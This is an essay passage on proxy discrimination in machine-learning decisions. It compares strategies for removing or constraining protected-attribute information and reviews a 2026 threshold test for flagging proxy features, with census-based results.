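One position is to remove everything that predicts the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues write that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. The best argument for this is that it does not rely on the task label. At the firm where managers favoured people who talk like graduates, the ratings are biased, so keeping whatever predicts a good rating would preserve the bias. Removing every predictor also suits a company that supplies representations to others and can't know how they will use them. But it removes real qualifications too, and it stops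 an admissions model from taking a poor applicant's circumstances into account.

Another position is to remove only the information about the attribute that the task does not need. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, argue that decisions should rest on "aptitude", a quality that matters for the task and does not depend on group membership. The same aptitude can show up differently in different groups, so their method needs a mapping that matches facts about one group to equivalent facts about another. For example, if a self-taught programmer and a graduate were equally able, the mapping would treat the programmer's portfolio as equivalent to the graduate's degree.

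Sonna and Grastien illustrate the problem with a credit applicant called Yahya. A few facts guaranteed his good credit rating, including that he was single and wanted to buy a car. His gender was not among them. But the dataset contained no single women who wanted to buy a car, so the explanation could apply only to men, and they count the decision as proxy discrimination. This result depends heavily on the dataset, because single women do buy cars. The mapping is a bigger difficulty, since aptitude can't be observed directly and someone has to decide what counts as equivalent. Task-conditional erasure, which targets conditional leakage, avoids the mapping but relies on the task label instead.

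The remaining position is to keep the information and constrain the decision. An engineer might require either demographic parity or equal approval rates across groups among qualified people. The argument for this is that information about someone's class does no harm until a model uses it against them. Keeping the information also allows a model to protect children or explain things more simply when a user asks. But Wang and colleagues point out that such constraints need demographic data for training and testing, which organizations often lack. Estimating the missing attributes from other features can make bias look larger or smaller than it is. A constraint on one decision also doesn't apply to other decisions, and a chatbot answers an unlimited range of questions.

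The best position depends on the system. Removing only what goes beyond the task makes sense for a model with one task and a defensible label, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. If the label records the opinions of biased managers, removing everything is safer. A general chatbot has no single task to condition on, and its users' education matters for only some questions. Keeping the information and testing the answers therefore seems most workable for chatbots, although testers still need some users or test profiles whose class and age they know.

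### A test for the proxy capacity of a feature

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding which input features are proxies and a way to alter them instead of deleting them. Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test looks for the part of a feature that reveals most about a group. Averages can hide such parts. In an older census dataset, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* measured how much native country reveals about race and found only 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, although all 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Sharma therefore divides a feature's values into regions, calculates the group's share of the people in each, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold:

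T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is how many times as common the region's values must be among group members as among everyone else. With a B of 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder for the smaller group to reach, because the values would have to be 614 times as common among its members as among everyone else.

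On 10,000 artificial records, the test detected features that revealed the group only within a narrow range of their values. In one case the highest share was 0.91, while the ordinary correlation between feature and group was 0.02.

For the test on real data, Sharma used 2018 census records from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The possible proxy was education, which had 24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate. The group was people recorded as "some other race alone", who made up 11.7% of the population but about 29% of people without a high-school diploma. With B set to 3, the threshold was 28%, so the test flagged education as a proxy.

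Sharma then trained a model to adjust each person's education value by an amount calculated from their other features. Training rewards a low maximum share and penalizes large adjustments. The table shows the results for a neural network with strong, medium and weak penalties, and for random noise. The last column gives the gain in AUROC for predicting income, compared with leaving education out.

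| Version of the education feature | Highest share of the group | Gain over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, strong penalty (0.2) | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, medium penalty (0.05) | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, weak penalty (0.001) | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 2 | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
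| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

With the medium penalty, education was no longer much of a proxy for the group by this test, and it kept about three-quarters of its value for predicting income. Adding enough noise to hide the group equally well destroyed nearly all of that value. The value was small to begin with, though, since deleting education altogether lowered the AUROC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

The adjustment also hides less than it appears to in the table. The model that predicts income receives the adjusted education value along with the other features. Since the adjustment is calculated from those features, a flexible enough model could work it out and undo it to recover the original education level. Together, the features therefore contain exactly as much information about race as before. Sharma acknowledges that several features can jointly reveal a group when none does so alone, and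 relies on disparate-impact testing to catch this. Federal credit regulators stopped requiring such testing in 2026.

The threshold is also a matter of judgement. Education counted as a proxy when B was set to 3. With B at 19, the value used in the artificial tests, the threshold would have been about 72% and education would have passed easily. Sharma lets each organization choose B and suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. The test therefore makes an organization's standard explicit and consistent, but the standard itself depends largely on existing conventions.

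Sharma did not test the method on class or age, but gives length of credit history as an example of a proxy for age. Nobody under 40 has a 40-year credit history. If a lender caps the value at ten years, the feature still distinguishes new borrowers from experienced ones but no longer separates people in their forties from pensioners. For chatbots, Sharma proposes a classifier that detects when a message reveals membership in a protected group and a second system that rewrites the message before it reaches the model. Neither has been built or tested, and rewriting could easily change what a person is asking.
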